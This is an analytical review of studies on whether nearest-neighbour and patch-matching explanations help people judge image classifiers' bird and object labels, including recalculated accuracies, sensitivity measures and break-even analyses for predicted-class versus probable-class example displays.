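The simplest of these classifiers, kNN, takes a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs, as described earlier. It compares whole photographs, so a similar background can count as much as a similar bill. The other two classifiers start with kNN's 50 nearest photographs, re-order them by comparing small patches, and take a vote among the new top 20. Each photograph has 49 patches, one for each position in the ResNet's 7 × 7 grid.

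EMD-Corr uses the earth mover's distance. Each patch gets a weight according to its estimated importance, and the method finds the cheapest way to move the weight on the input's patches onto the other photograph's patches. If $d_{ij}$ is the cosine distance between patch $i$ of the input and patch $j$ of the training photograph, and $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved between them, the method chooses the amounts that minimise

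$$\sum_{i=1}^{49}\sum_{j=1}^{49} d_{ij}f_{ij}.$$

It then adds up $d_{ij}f_{ij}$ for only the five pairs with the largest amounts moved. A small total means that the most important patches have close matches.

CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. It first uses a separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two photographs, to pair every patch of the input with a patch of the training photograph. It then discards the input patches with low estimated importance and adds up the cosine similarities of the five most similar remaining pairs.

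The screen shows up to five neighbours from the predicted class, with boxes around the five matched patches in each. Five pairs of patches was a compromise, because in early trials nine or more made the display too dense to interpret and three gave people too little information.

Comparing patches did not make the classifiers more accurate on birds. kNN classified 85.46% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 84.98% for EMD-Corr and 83.27% for CHM-Corr. Comparing patches was also slow. Re-ordering the candidates for 1,000 bird photographs took about 32 minutes with EMD-Corr and nearly two hours with CHM-Corr.

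The boxes also do not reliably mark the features people use to identify birds, since some lie partly or wholly on the background. When Nguyen and colleagues made CHM-Corr use five body parts of the kind that bird guides rely on, such as the beak and tail, its accuracy fell to about 81.5%, lower than with the patches it selects itself.

### What marked and unmarked examples did on birds

The bird experiment had 355 lay participants in six groups of about 60, and another 354 people did the same task on ImageNet. The no-examples group judged labels from an ordinary ResNet-50. Three groups saw neighbours from kNN, EMD-Corr or CHM-Corr. The last two groups, EMD-NN and CHM-NN, saw the neighbours from EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr without the boxes. Comparing the groups with and without boxes separates the effect of the boxes from the effect of the pictures.

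Each participant had to pass a short check without a mistake before judging 30 test photographs. Half of the sampled labels were right.

| Display | Accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | Accuracy if 85% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.50% | 90% | 59% | 1.05 | 82% |
| kNN | 64.75% | 96% | 67% | 1.35 | 87% |
| EMD-NN, no boxes | 64.12% | 93% | 65% | 1.09 | 84% |
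| CHM-NN, no boxes | 65.72% | 93% | 61% | 1.17 | 85% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes | 67.64% | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | 80% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes | 69.72% | 86% | 47% | 1.17 | 81% |

Nguyen and colleagues report the accuracies and some of the acceptance rates. The other acceptance rates are calculated from each group's accuracy and overall share of acceptances, and the last two columns are calculated from the acceptance rates. They also report in the appendix that kNN users accepted 81.53% of labels. That figure combines right and wrong labels, so it is not the rate of over-reliance, which was about 67%.

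Unmarked examples made little difference to accuracy on this test. All three groups that saw them finished within 1.4 points of the group with no examples, two slightly below it and one slightly above. But the examples did change how people answered. kNN users accepted more labels, both correct and incorrect, and in 13 cases they accepted the classifier's label of Caspian Tern for an Elegant Tern, the same confusion as in the *PCNN* example.

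Examples with boxes raised accuracy by 2.1 points for EMD-Corr and 4.2 points for CHM-Corr compared with no examples. Both groups that saw boxes did significantly better than every group that didn't. In the more careful comparison, with the same classifier's unmarked neighbours, the boxes raised accuracy by 3.5 and 4.0 points.

But on these figures, the boxes did not make people better at telling right labels from wrong ones. CHM-Corr and CHM-NN users have the same sensitivity (d′), and EMD-Corr users have a slightly lower d′ than EMD-NN users. With boxes, people rejected more wrong labels and also more right ones. A group with the no-examples d′ of 1.05 would score about 70%, as good as CHM-Corr's result, if it set its threshold at the best point for this test.

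Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this could happen because people lose confidence in the AI when they see that some of its boxes cover background. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a Sayornis, a kind of flycatcher, as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw kNN's neighbours accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's boxes rejected it. The researchers chose this example because it shows the contrast, and a general increase in suspicion would produce many such cases.

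The last column of the table reverses the ranking. If 85% of labels were right, as is roughly true for these classifiers, and people kept the same acceptance rates, kNN users would score about 87% and the two groups with boxes would score 80% and 81%. Accepting every label would score 85%, so only kNN users would do better, and only slightly. These are rough estimates, because people might well behave differently if errors were rarer. Still, a designer who chose CHM-Corr for its 69.72% could easily end up with the less accurate system in practice.

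Whether examples helped on birds depends on the measure. Unmarked neighbours did not help on the balanced test. kNN's neighbours may have improved sensitivity, since kNN's d′ is the highest in the table, and on a realistic mix they look clearly better than no examples. This last finding needs some caution because the kNN and no-examples groups judged labels from different classifiers on different samples of photographs, and kNN's mistakes may have been easier to separate from its correct answers. Also, when a group accepts 96% of right labels, d′ is sensitive to small changes in that rate.

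The confidence scores also differed. The ResNet's score is a softmax output, while the others show the winning class's share of the 20 votes. The ResNet gives at least 75% confidence to 83% of the bird photographs, kNN to 62% and CHM-Corr to 48%. Lower scores could partly explain why CHM-Corr users were more suspicious than the no-examples group, but not why they differed from CHM-NN users, who saw the same scores. kNN users accepted the most labels despite seeing lower scores than the no-examples group, so the pictures must have been fairly persuasive.

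### A conflicting result on everyday objects

On ImageNet, the 2022 experiment contradicts the 2021 one. People with no examples scored 81.56%, higher than every group with examples. kNN users scored lowest, at 75.76%, and the other four groups fell between 77% and 79%. Boxes made no significant difference.

The acceptance rates imply that people without examples accepted about 29% of wrong labels, while people shown nearest-neighbour examples accepted about 44%. In the 2021 experiment, by contrast, examples slightly reduced the share of wrong labels people accepted.

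The 2021 result is better evidence about the effect of examples for everyday objects, because all its groups judged labels from one classifier on the same set of photographs. In the 2022 study, the labels came from different classifiers, which made different mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest this may explain the conflict between the results. This is plausible because kNN makes a mistake only when the wrong class wins the vote among the input's nearest neighbours, so there will usually be convincing pictures of that class to show. A ResNet can choose a wrong class that has no convincing neighbours.

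### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

The 2022 paper also claims complementary accuracy on both collections. The claim concerns an arrangement in which the AI decides alone whenever its confidence reaches a cut-off, and a person judges the label in the remaining cases. If the AI keeps a share $X$ of the photographs, then

$$\text{team accuracy} = X\times\text{AI accuracy} + (1-X)\times\text{human accuracy},$$

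where each accuracy refers to the photographs that the AI or the person handles. Nobody worked in such a team. Nguyen and colleagues calculated the results afterwards from the judgements people had already made.

| Classifier and display | Birds: AI alone | Birds: team | ImageNet: AI alone | ImageNet: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no examples | 87.38% | 87.45% | 86.11% | 88.63% |
| kNN | 87.40% | 86.66% | 85.95% | 87.24% |
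| EMD-Corr | 86.88% | 86.86% | 85.91% | 88.02% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.48% | 86.25% | 85.36% | 87.89% |

"AI alone" means that the AI accepts its own label when its confidence is above a cut-off and rejects it otherwise. Rejecting a wrong label counts as correct, which is why the ResNet scores 87.38% on birds although only 85.83% of its labels are right. This is a fair baseline for the team, which beats it on birds by an average of 0.02 points.

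The comparison with people alone, who saw the AI's label but no examples, is much less fair. Their 65.50% comes from a sample in which half the labels were wrong, while the team's 87.45% is calculated with the actual proportion of wrong labels. With that proportion, the same acceptance rates would give people alone about 83%.

Most of the remaining four or five points comes from having people judge fewer photographs. With a cut-off of 0.55, the ResNet handles 92% of the bird photographs alone and is right on 89.85% of them. People judge its labels for the other 8% and are right 59.27% of the time. Judging from the classifier's figures, about 61% of the labels below the cut-off are wrong, so a rule that rejected them all would be right slightly more often than people were.

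The calculation has another weakness for both collections: it takes human accuracy from the experiment, where wrong labels were far more common than in practice. Below the 0.55 cut-off for birds, people judged 298 wrong labels and only 31 right ones. Their accuracy could be higher than 59% with a realistic share of right labels, but even if they accepted every right label in that group, the team would beat the AI by less than one point.

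The claim holds up better on ImageNet. With a confidence cut-off of 0.45, people judged the 11.5% of photographs on which the AI was least confident, and were right on 84.62% of their trials. About 90% of those trials showed a wrong label, compared with roughly 63% in practice, so the reported gain of 2.52 points may be somewhat off. But the team would still beat the AI if people accepted more than about one in eight of the right labels in this group, which they almost certainly did.

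None of this gain depends on examples. In both collections, the most accurate team was the one in which people saw only the ResNet's label and confidence score. On birds, kNN's examples turned the team's tiny advantage into a loss of 0.74 points. People in that team were right on only 51% of the cases that kNN passed to them. Most of kNN's labels for those cases were wrong, but people accepted about half of the labels after seeing five similar-looking birds.

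## Why a close match can mislead

The kNN search picks photographs that resemble the input, without checking whether the label is correct. The five birds it shows therefore look like the input whether the label is right or wrong, so people who accepted a wrong label after seeing them weren't necessarily careless.

The resemblance comes from two selections that use the same features. The classifier picks the species that best fits the input, and the search then picks the closest photographs of that species. If an Elegant Tern's features lie close to those of Caspian Terns, the classifier is likely to get the bird wrong, and the search is likely to find photographs of Caspian Terns that look very much like it. The pictures therefore add much less evidence for the label than they seem to. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues blame this resemblance for people's readiness to accept wrong labels. They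 put the rate at 81.5%, but in the 2022 experiment that figure was the share of all labels, right and wrong, that kNN users accepted.

The wrong labels that the most people accepted in the 2022 bird experiment fit this account. Among the photographs that people judged correctly less than a quarter of the time, 21 kNN users accepted "Western Gull" for a California Gull, 12 accepted "American Crow" for a Fish Crow, and 11 accepted "Brewer's Blackbird" for a Rusty Blackbird. In the group without neighbours, 17 people accepted "Common Tern" for a Forster's Tern. People confuse look-alike species with or without neighbours, and a search inside the predicted class does not show them the other species.

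### How much a good match is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change that a good match justifies. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{match})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{match})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The last fraction measures the strength of the evidence, and is large only if good matches are much more common when the label is right than when it is wrong.

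In an invented example, a classifier labels 10,000 bird photographs and gets 85% of them right. The pictures from the predicted class look like a good match in 95% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. The last two rows of the table concern a rival class, introduced below.

| What the person sees (invented numbers) | Label right | Label wrong | Share of labels right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 8,500 | 1,500 | 85% |
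| Good match with the predicted class | 8,075 | 1,200 | 87% |
| Poor match with the predicted class | 425 | 300 | 59% |
| Rival class looks closer | 1,275 | 900 | 59% |
| Rival class doesn't look closer | 7,225 | 600 | 92% |

A good match raises the chance that the label is right by only two percentage points, because good matches are only 1.19 times as common for right labels (95%) as for wrong ones (80%). A poor match is much stronger evidence against the label, but only 725 of the 10,000 photographs have one, and even their labels are more likely right than wrong.

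The fraction is invented, but it isn't absurdly low. In the 2021 dog experiment, people with examples accepted 79.6% of correct labels and 67.0% of wrong ones, also a ratio of 1.19. Accepting a label isn't quite the same as seeing a good match, because people could also use the label and confidence score.

Showing several pictures can mislead people further if they count each one as separate evidence for the label. Multiplying the odds by 1.19 for each of five pictures would give a probability of 93%. But if one Caspian Tern picture matches the input because the two species look alike, the other four will probably match for the same reason, so the correct probability stays near 87%.

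A good match is stronger evidence that a label is right when wrong labels rarely come with one. If only 20% of wrong labels did, a good match would raise the chance that the label is right from 85% to 96%. Everyday objects are probably closer to this case. For example, the bee eater's wrong label came with three lorikeets that looked obviously different from it.

Now suppose the screen also shows a photograph from a rival class, and the rival looks closer to the input than the predicted class does in 60% of the wrong cases and 15% of the right ones. This comparison is better evidence than a good match. But with 8,500 right labels and 1,500 wrong ones, the rival looks closer in 1,275 right cases and 900 wrong ones, so the label is still right 59% of the time when the rival looks closer. The search also selected the rival's photograph for its resemblance to the input, so the photograph can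 lead people to reject a correct label.

A person who rejected the label whenever the rival looked closer would be right on 8,125 of the 10,000 photographs, or 81%, while a person who accepted every label would be right on 85%. If half the labels were wrong instead of 15%, the same rule would be right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for accepting every label.

### Network similarity and human similarity

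The example assumes that the search and the person agree about what looks similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, tested this assumption on ProtoPNet, a classifier that stores small patches of training photographs, called prototypes, and labels an input by how closely its patches match them. If $d$ is the distance between the features of a patch and those of a prototype, the similarity score is

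$$\log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The score rises as $d$ falls and depends on nothing else, so two patches can score highly without sharing anything a person could point to.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB-200, each built on a different standard network. In their first experiment, they took photographs that the network labelled correctly and matched sensibly, such as by matching a head prototype to the bird's head. They then altered part of the photograph to move the match, changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is too little for people to notice. In their examples, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach with a very high score, and still gave the right label.

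In their second experiment, they saved the photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and trained the networks again. Test photographs of these species got high similarity scores when they had the same compression, and the scores dropped sharply without it, although a person can barely tell the two versions apart. The networks had learned to use traces of the compression, and a user could not tell this from the matched patches. The same problem could easily arise by accident in a collection that took its photographs of some species from a different source.

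Birdwatchers' photos are unlikely to be altered with tailored noise, so the first experiment mainly shows that such mismatches are possible. Hoffmann and colleagues also think the problem isn't severe for birds, because people easily notice when a match makes no sense, and they worry more about medical images. But people may not notice a bad match when it is a whole photograph of a similar bird, which will look sensible even if the network matched it by its background. Training on altered images made the matches more stable but lowered the networks' accuracy. Another possible remedy is to retrain the similarity measure.

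Ordinary photographs can produce mismatches too. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) searched the whole training set for neighbours instead of only the predicted class. In one case, the classifier correctly labelled a Nashville Warbler, but the photograph's three nearest neighbours were a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. In another, the classifier called a Tennessee Warbler an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three neighbours were Tennessee Warblers. A search inside the predicted class would have hidden both disagreements, and for the second bird it would have shown three Orange-crowned Warblers instead.

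### Neighbours that had no part in the decision

The neighbours and the label can disagree because, in most of these systems, the network chooses the label before the search runs, without using the neighbours. The classifier's last layer also gives each feature a different weight for each class, while the distance used in the search counts all 2,048 features equally.

The ResNet-50 classified 85.83% of bird photographs correctly, while Nguyen and colleagues got 60.20% by re-ranking with plain feature similarity. The two methods must therefore choose different species for at least a quarter of the photographs, though that minimum would be lower if the oddly low 60.20% is an underestimate.

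People can use five close matches as evidence about which species a bird could be, but the pictures can't show whether the classifier relied on the background. A person who sees them may well conclude, without support, that it compared the bills and wing patterns. kNN avoids this problem because the neighbours' labels determine its prediction.

### Photographs that represent their class badly

In many bird species, males, females and juveniles look different, and the plumage changes with the season. Thirty photographs may include very few winter birds or juveniles. If the input is a female and most photographs of her species show males, the closest-looking example may be a female of another species. One participant in Morrison and colleagues' study said the AI should sound less certain about females, juveniles and winter birds, and about photographs with odd lighting or angles.

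The comparator in *PCNN* had similar trouble. Nguyen and colleagues found that when it wrongly judged two images to be from different classes, the images differed noticeably in things like lighting or angle. An untrained person comparing by eye will probably make many of the same mistakes.

A close match can also have the wrong label. If one of the Stanford Cars photographs that appear under two labels turns up as a neighbour, the person may see a perfect match under the wrong name, and comparing the pictures more carefully would not help. Nguyen and colleagues found these pairs while examining the comparator's errors, where such pairs would be overrepresented, so the finding is weak evidence of how common they are.

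The right class may also be missing from the screen altogether. With predicted-class examples, it is always missing when the label is wrong. Adding the next most probable classes helps, and the accuracy figures for Nguyen and colleagues' ResNet-50s imply how much:

| Classes on the screen | Birds: wrong labels with the right class missing | Cars | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
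| 2 | 49% | 37% | 38% |
| 3 | 32% | 22% | 20% |
| 5 | 18% | 12% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 6% | 4% |

When a bird is mislabelled, showing one rival species alongside the label includes the right species about half the time. Even when five species are shown, nearly one in five wrong labels comes with no picture of the right species, so anyone who picks the best match will pick a wrong one. They could still be right to reject the label. These figures cover only birds from the 200 species in the collection. For any other bird, no display includes the right species.

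### Experiments with faulty explanations

Morrison and colleagues also tested how people react when the neighbours agree or disagree with the AI's label. They recruited 136 people through birding and conservation groups and Prolific, and used a six-bird test to sort them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Everyone named 12 birds, first alone and then after seeing the AI's label and an explanation. For 67 people, the explanation was the three nearest training photographs, without their species names. The other 69 got a computer-generated sentence describing the bird.

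Half of the 12 labels were wrong. Half of the right labels and half of the wrong ones came with what the paper calls an "incorrect" explanation. For picture explanations, this meant that at least two of the three pictures showed a species other than the predicted one. A "correct" explanation had three pictures of the predicted species, even if the label was wrong. A wrong label with a "correct" explanation is therefore what predicted-class examples ordinarily give when the prediction is wrong.

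Even experts who could identify a bird unaided were often misled by three convincing pictures of a similar species. When they had named a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong label, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the pictures disagreed with the label, but only 29% of the time if all three agreed with it. One sentence in the paper states the opposite, but the figures, the regression coefficient and the discussion all support this result.

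Pictures that agreed with the label helped when the label was right. Among people whose first answer was wrong, more switched to the AI's right answer with matching pictures than with mismatched ones. The difference was 26 percentage points for non-experts and 16 points for experts, though the evidence for experts is weak (p = 0.10). Matching pictures therefore seem to have made experts more willing to accept both right and wrong labels, as a lower threshold for acceptance would.

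Non-experts kept their right answers about equally often with either kind of picture, but this comparison is based on very few answers. The reported accuracies imply that non-experts in the picture group named only 25 of 300 birds correctly on their own, and only about a dozen of those answers would have been paired with a wrong label. Across right and wrong labels, their final accuracy was 49.33% when the pictures agreed with the label and 36.67% when they didn't. With sentences, the figures were 48.81% and 42.86%.

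The experiment also varied how assertive the explanations were. Some used words like "definitely", some used "might be", and the rest used neither. The wording had no measurable effect on whether people followed the AI, although 31 participants mentioned the AI's confidence when asked which tone they preferred.

Morrison and colleagues conclude that pictures deceive people more than sentences do. They measure deception by combining the change in how often people switch to a right label with the change in how often they keep a right answer of their own:

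$$\sqrt{(\text{change in switching})^2+(\text{change in keeping})^2}.$$

This comes to 0.32 with pictures and 0.11 with sentences for experts, and 0.26 and 0.06 for non-experts. The measure does not fully support the conclusion. Squaring the changes removes their direction, so an expert who correctly ignores a wrong label because the pictures are mismatched adds to the total in the same way as one who follows it. The faults also differ in size, since a faulty sentence might get one detail wrong, such as the colour of a warbler's head, while a faulty set of pictures could show three different species.

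Morrison and colleagues looked for inputs where the search had produced mismatched pictures, so the two conditions used different birds, and some may have been harder to identify. Some "incorrect" sets also showed the right species. For example, an expert who saw three pictures of the correct bird, a Tennessee Warbler, beside a wrong label had good reason to reject the label. The gap between 57% and 29% is large enough that some of it is probably real, but it combines the harm from pictures that agree with a wrong label and the help from pictures of the right bird.

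Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, tested whether incorrect AI explanations still harm people's performance after they stop using the AI. Their 160 participants classified the architectural styles of buildings in one of four conditions: no AI, labels only, labels with correct explanations, or labels with incorrect explanations. People given incorrect explanations did worse both with the AI and later on their own, even though the labels they had seen were correct. Spitzer and colleagues call this a misinformation effect, because people had learned wrong ways to distinguish the styles.

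Spitzer and colleagues tested text explanations, so their result may not carry over fully to photographs. Someone who learns from a false explanation learns a false rule, whereas someone who studies a correctly labelled photograph of a Caspian Tern learns something true about Caspian Terns, even when the input is an Elegant Tern. The photograph misleads by suggesting that the input is also a Caspian Tern. Mislabelled photographs would be closer to the false explanations in the study.

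*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites some studies in which explanations raised trust even when they were wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations lowered it. It also points out that people bring their own intuitions to pictures, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from the explanation. The same problem applies to bird images, because people can see features such as the beak without an AI's help.

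### Can people learn to discount the examples?

With the invented numbers above, someone who knows how the search works could allow for it by giving a good match almost no weight and treating a poor match as a reason to look again. If people learned to do this, predicted-class examples would be much less likely to mislead them.

People sometimes discount explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a Eurovision song was a winner or a loser, and gave some of them "bogus" explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI worked. Fewer of these people followed the AI, and participants in general tended to go with their own intuition. This may apply less to identifying terns, since people probably have fewer opinions about terns than about pop songs.

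In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), people commented on several kinds of explanation for a bird-identification app and liked, among other things, being able to spot the AI's mistakes. One objected that "Very few bird species are differentiated based on their feet," which is the kind of knowledge people need to dismiss a bad match. But these comments are opinions, not measurements of performance, and Kim and colleagues found in *HIVE* that people tended to believe prototype explanations even when the predictions were wrong.

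In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, participants saw an image from one of two classes, guessed whether a classifier would label it correctly, and also gave their own answer. Those who saw the image's nearest neighbours predicted the classifier's result better, but in some cases their own answers were significantly worse than those of people without neighbours, particularly when the neighbours included images from the wrong class. Participants' comments suggest that this happened because people with neighbours looked for a pattern across the set and paid less attention to the image they were judging. People without neighbours mostly discussed details of the image.

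People also need feedback on their answers before they can learn from experience to discount the examples. A birdwatcher who accepts "Caspian Tern" for an Elegant Tern will usually not find out, and each unnoticed error makes the matches seem more reliable.

Perfect discounting would bring someone's belief after a good match back down to about 87%, but they still couldn't tell the 1,200 wrong labels with good matches from the 8,075 right ones. For that, they need information that the pictures don't contain. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, gave people such information by describing how well an AI performs on particular groups of cases. In their study of 225 participants, which covered fake reviews, satellite images and birds, the descriptions could raise the accuracy of people working with the AI, partly by helping them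 identify its failures and partly by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate. A warning that the classifier often confuses Elegant and Caspian Terns would be one such description, and would give people a reason to doubt the label even when all five pictures match.

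## The experiment that compares predicted-class with probable-class examples

Photographs of rival species, like a written warning, can give people a reason to doubt a label. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on birds by comparing predicted-class with probable-class examples, showing five photographs in each display. People who saw probable-class examples were ten percentage points more accurate at accepting or rejecting the AI's labels. However, they also rejected more than twice the share of correct labels. The same behaviour would make them less accurate when most labels are correct, as they are for this classifier.

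### Thirty yes-or-no questions about birds

The labels came from C × S, the re-ranking system, which labels 88.59% of the bird photographs correctly. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 300 photographs that it had labelled correctly and 300 that it had labelled wrongly. Those 300 errors are nearly half of the about 660 it makes on the whole test set. Each participant judged 30 photographs chosen at random from the 600.

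The instructions introduced the AI as a robot called Sam and asked people to compare the input image with the five birds in the explanation. People then answered yes or no to a question such as "Is this bird a Painted Bunting?" In the example from Nguyen and colleagues' conference slides, each photograph is labelled with its species name.

| | Predicted-class examples | Probable-class examples |
|---|---|---|
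| Participants | 33 | 27 |
| Trials with a right label | 465 | 406 |
| Trials with a wrong label | 525 | 404 |
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Over-reliance fell from about 78% to 51%, and false rejection rose from 9% to 20%. The difference in accuracy is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

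About 53% of the labels shown to the predicted-class group were wrong, so rejecting every label without looking at the pictures would have scored 53%, only 1.5 points less than the group did. Slightly less than 50% of the probable-class group's labels were wrong. This difference, which probably arose by chance, exaggerates the benefit of probable-class examples, because people with predicted-class examples did much worse on wrong labels than on right ones. Giving right and wrong labels equal weight changes the scores to 56.6% for the predicted-class group and 64.5% for the probable-class group, which shrinks the gap from 10.0 points to 7.9.

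### More suspicion, and perhaps better discrimination

Nguyen and colleagues don't report d′, but the acceptance rates imply approximate values. For predicted-class and probable-class examples respectively, these are

$$z(0.910)-z(0.777)\approx 0.58,\qquad z(0.798)-z(0.507)\approx 0.82.$$

Both groups leaned towards accepting the label, but people shown probable-class examples leaned much less than people shown predicted-class examples. In the same units, their threshold for accepting a label was 0.43 below the midpoint between the two evidence distributions, compared with about 1.05 below it for the predicted-class group.

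If people shown predicted-class examples had kept their d′ of 0.58 but adopted the other group's threshold, they would have scored about 60.4% on an even mix of right and wrong labels. By this calculation, the change in threshold accounts for nearly half of the 7.9-point gap. If we change d′ first and the threshold second, the threshold accounts for about two thirds. So a little over half of the gain probably comes from people answering "no" more often.

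The rest appears to come from better discrimination. With a d′ of 0.58, the best possible threshold gives 61.4% accuracy on an even mix, three points below the probable-class group's score. In the 2022 bird experiment, by contrast, boxes around matching patches raised accuracy without raising d′.

The evidence for better discrimination is fairly weak, though. The rise of 0.24 in d′ is about 1.7 times its standard error, if all the trials count as independent. The calculation also uses group averages, which tend to make d′ look slightly too small when people have different thresholds, but the spread between participants suggests an effect of only a few per cent in either group. A larger study could easily find half the improvement, or none. The drop in over-reliance is much more certain.

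### When most labels are right

In ordinary use, C × S would be right on far more than half of the photographs. If people accepted and rejected labels at the same rates as in the experiment, the results for 1,000 bird photographs would be roughly as follows:

| Per 1,000 photographs, calculated from the group rates | Predicted-class examples | Probable-class examples | Accept every label |
|---|---|---|---|
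| Right labels accepted | 806 | 707 | 886 |
| Right labels rejected | 80 | 179 | 0 |
| Wrong labels rejected | 25 | 56 | 0 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 89 | 58 | 114 |
| Accuracy | 83.2% | 76.3% | 88.6% |

Probable-class examples now do worse than predicted-class examples by about seven points. They reduce over-reliance by 27 points and increase false rejections by 11, but the rise in false rejections has the larger effect because right labels outnumber wrong ones by nearly eight to one. Neither kind of example does as well as accepting every label.

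If $p$ is the share of labels that are right, the two displays give equal accuracy when

$$0.910p+0.223(1-p)=0.798p+0.493(1-p),$$

which gives $p\approx 0.71$. Accepting every label also overtakes both displays at about 71%. With a classifier less accurate than that (but right at least 40% of the time or so), people would do best with probable-class examples. With a more accurate one, they would do best by accepting everything. Predicted-class examples come first only in a sliver around 71%, less than one point wide.

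With only 60 participants, and allowing for the variation between them, the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties. Even the top of that range is below 88.59%, so the ranking for this classifier is fairly safe if people's behaviour stays the same.

Of the ten classifiers whose predictions Nguyen and colleagues re-ranked, only the three bird networks pretrained on ImageNet score below 71% on their own, and re-ranking raises all three to just above that. A bird app's accuracy could still fall below 71% in use if people's photographs are blurrier than those in the test set or show species missing from the app's list.

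Another possibility is to show rival species only when the classifier is unsure. In the 2022 paper, about 39% of the ResNet-50's bird labels with confidence below 0.55 were right. If people judged right and wrong labels as accurately as they did in this experiment, they would score 61% on such a mix with probable-class examples and 49% with predicted-class examples. That is a large advantage, but automatically rejecting all of these labels would also score 61%.

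### When a missed error costs more

Accuracy gives false rejections and wrong acceptances equal weight, but one is often worse than the other. In the table above, probable-class examples help people catch 31 more errors per 1,000 photographs but also lead to 99 more false rejections. They are therefore the better display if accepting a wrong label is more than about 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a right one.

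If an expert reviewed every label that people rejected and always named the species correctly, the final labels would be right for 94.2% of photographs with probable-class examples, compared with 91.1% with predicted-class examples. With probable-class examples, the expert would have to review 235 photographs instead of 105. Only about 24% of the rejected labels would be wrong in either case, so the expert would review more photographs without a higher share of them needing correction. The experiment did not test whether rejecting the labels with the lowest confidence would select cases for review just as well.

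Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that people were less accurate when the AI's label was right, and say this is because they doubted the AI more often. They warn in their conclusion that showing several probable classes should not lower people's confidence so much that it harms their decisions, especially when the stakes are high and time is short. The calculation above suggests that this problem could arise in ordinary use, even without time pressure.

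### Would people behave the same way if errors were rare?

The experiment used a roughly even mix of right and wrong labels, so it can't show how acceptance rates change with the mix. People who find that Sam is nearly always right may well become more willing to accept Sam's labels. They would then reject fewer correct labels but miss a larger share of Sam's errors.

The displays might then differ by less than the gap between 83.2% and 76.3% in the table. If people with probable-class examples still rejected 49% of wrong labels, they would need to accept about 87.5% of right ones, instead of 79.8%, to match the predicted-class group's 83.2%. They would need to accept about 93.6% to match the score for accepting every label.

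Both cases require better discrimination, because people reject the same share of wrong labels but fewer right ones. If d′ stays at 0.82 and only the threshold moves, people can gain very little over accepting every label. With a classifier that is right 88.59% of the time, people using the best possible threshold would accept more than 99% of right labels and about 98% of wrong ones. Their accuracy would be about 88.64%, or one extra correct decision in every 2,000.

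The assumption that people's behaviour stays the same therefore greatly affects how much probable-class examples would hurt accuracy, but has much less effect on whether they could help. People tell right labels from wrong ones so poorly, and the classifier makes so few errors, that they could beat it only by a negligible amount, however sensibly they adjusted. To do better, they would need pictures that separate right from wrong labels more clearly, or some knowledge of birds.

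### Did the rival species provide evidence, or only doubt?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to the "contrastive evidence" that probable-class examples give people. With an Elegant Tern next to a Caspian Tern, people can check which one the input resembles more. On this account, someone who rejects "Caspian Tern" has noticed a specific reason to, such as a thinner bill. On their project page, they add that people who see only the predicted species don't know that other very similar birds exist.

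If people compare the species, they should reject wrong labels more often without rejecting many more right ones, and d′ should rise. If the pictures only tell them that similar species exist, they should become more suspicious of every label. There is some evidence for both explanations, but the evidence for the second is stronger.

A third display, with one photograph of the predicted species and four of species chosen at random, could have separated the accounts better. If people rejected just as many labels with this display, seeing other names would be enough to cause doubt. If they rejected fewer, the rivals' resemblance to the input would matter.

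The experiment also changed two things at once, because probable-class examples add four rival species and remove four of the five photographs of the predicted species. If the input shows a female and the single example shows a male, a person may reject a correct label that five photographs would have supported. Some of the extra false rejections could therefore come from the missing photographs rather than from the rivals. A display with three photographs of the predicted species and one from each of two rivals might keep more of the benefit, but that needs testing.

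Better examples can apparently help people find errors without making them reject so many correct labels. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports an experiment in which 98 people judged a classifier's labels for characters in the Kannada script. The search chose neighbours that reflected the typical features of a class, instead of just the ones closest to the input. With these neighbours, non-experts identified errors significantly better than with ordinary nearest neighbours, and they still agreed appropriately with correct predictions. An increase in d′ would produce this pattern. But the method changes how the search picks neighbours, so the result doesn't test the probable-class display.

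### The result for dogs

Nguyen and colleagues mention in a 2024 workshop version of the paper that they also ran the comparison on Stanford Dogs. The study's public interface on Hugging Face, *PCNN-StanfordDogs-HumanStudy*, likewise has one set of images for each display. In their slides, they report accuracy of 63.55% with predicted-class examples and 69.21% with probable-class examples, a gain of 5.66 points. They also claim in the slides that identification of AI errors improved significantly on both birds and dogs.

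This makes it less likely that the bird result depends on something peculiar to the bird photographs. The support is weaker than an independent replication would provide, because the same researchers ran both studies with the same two displays.

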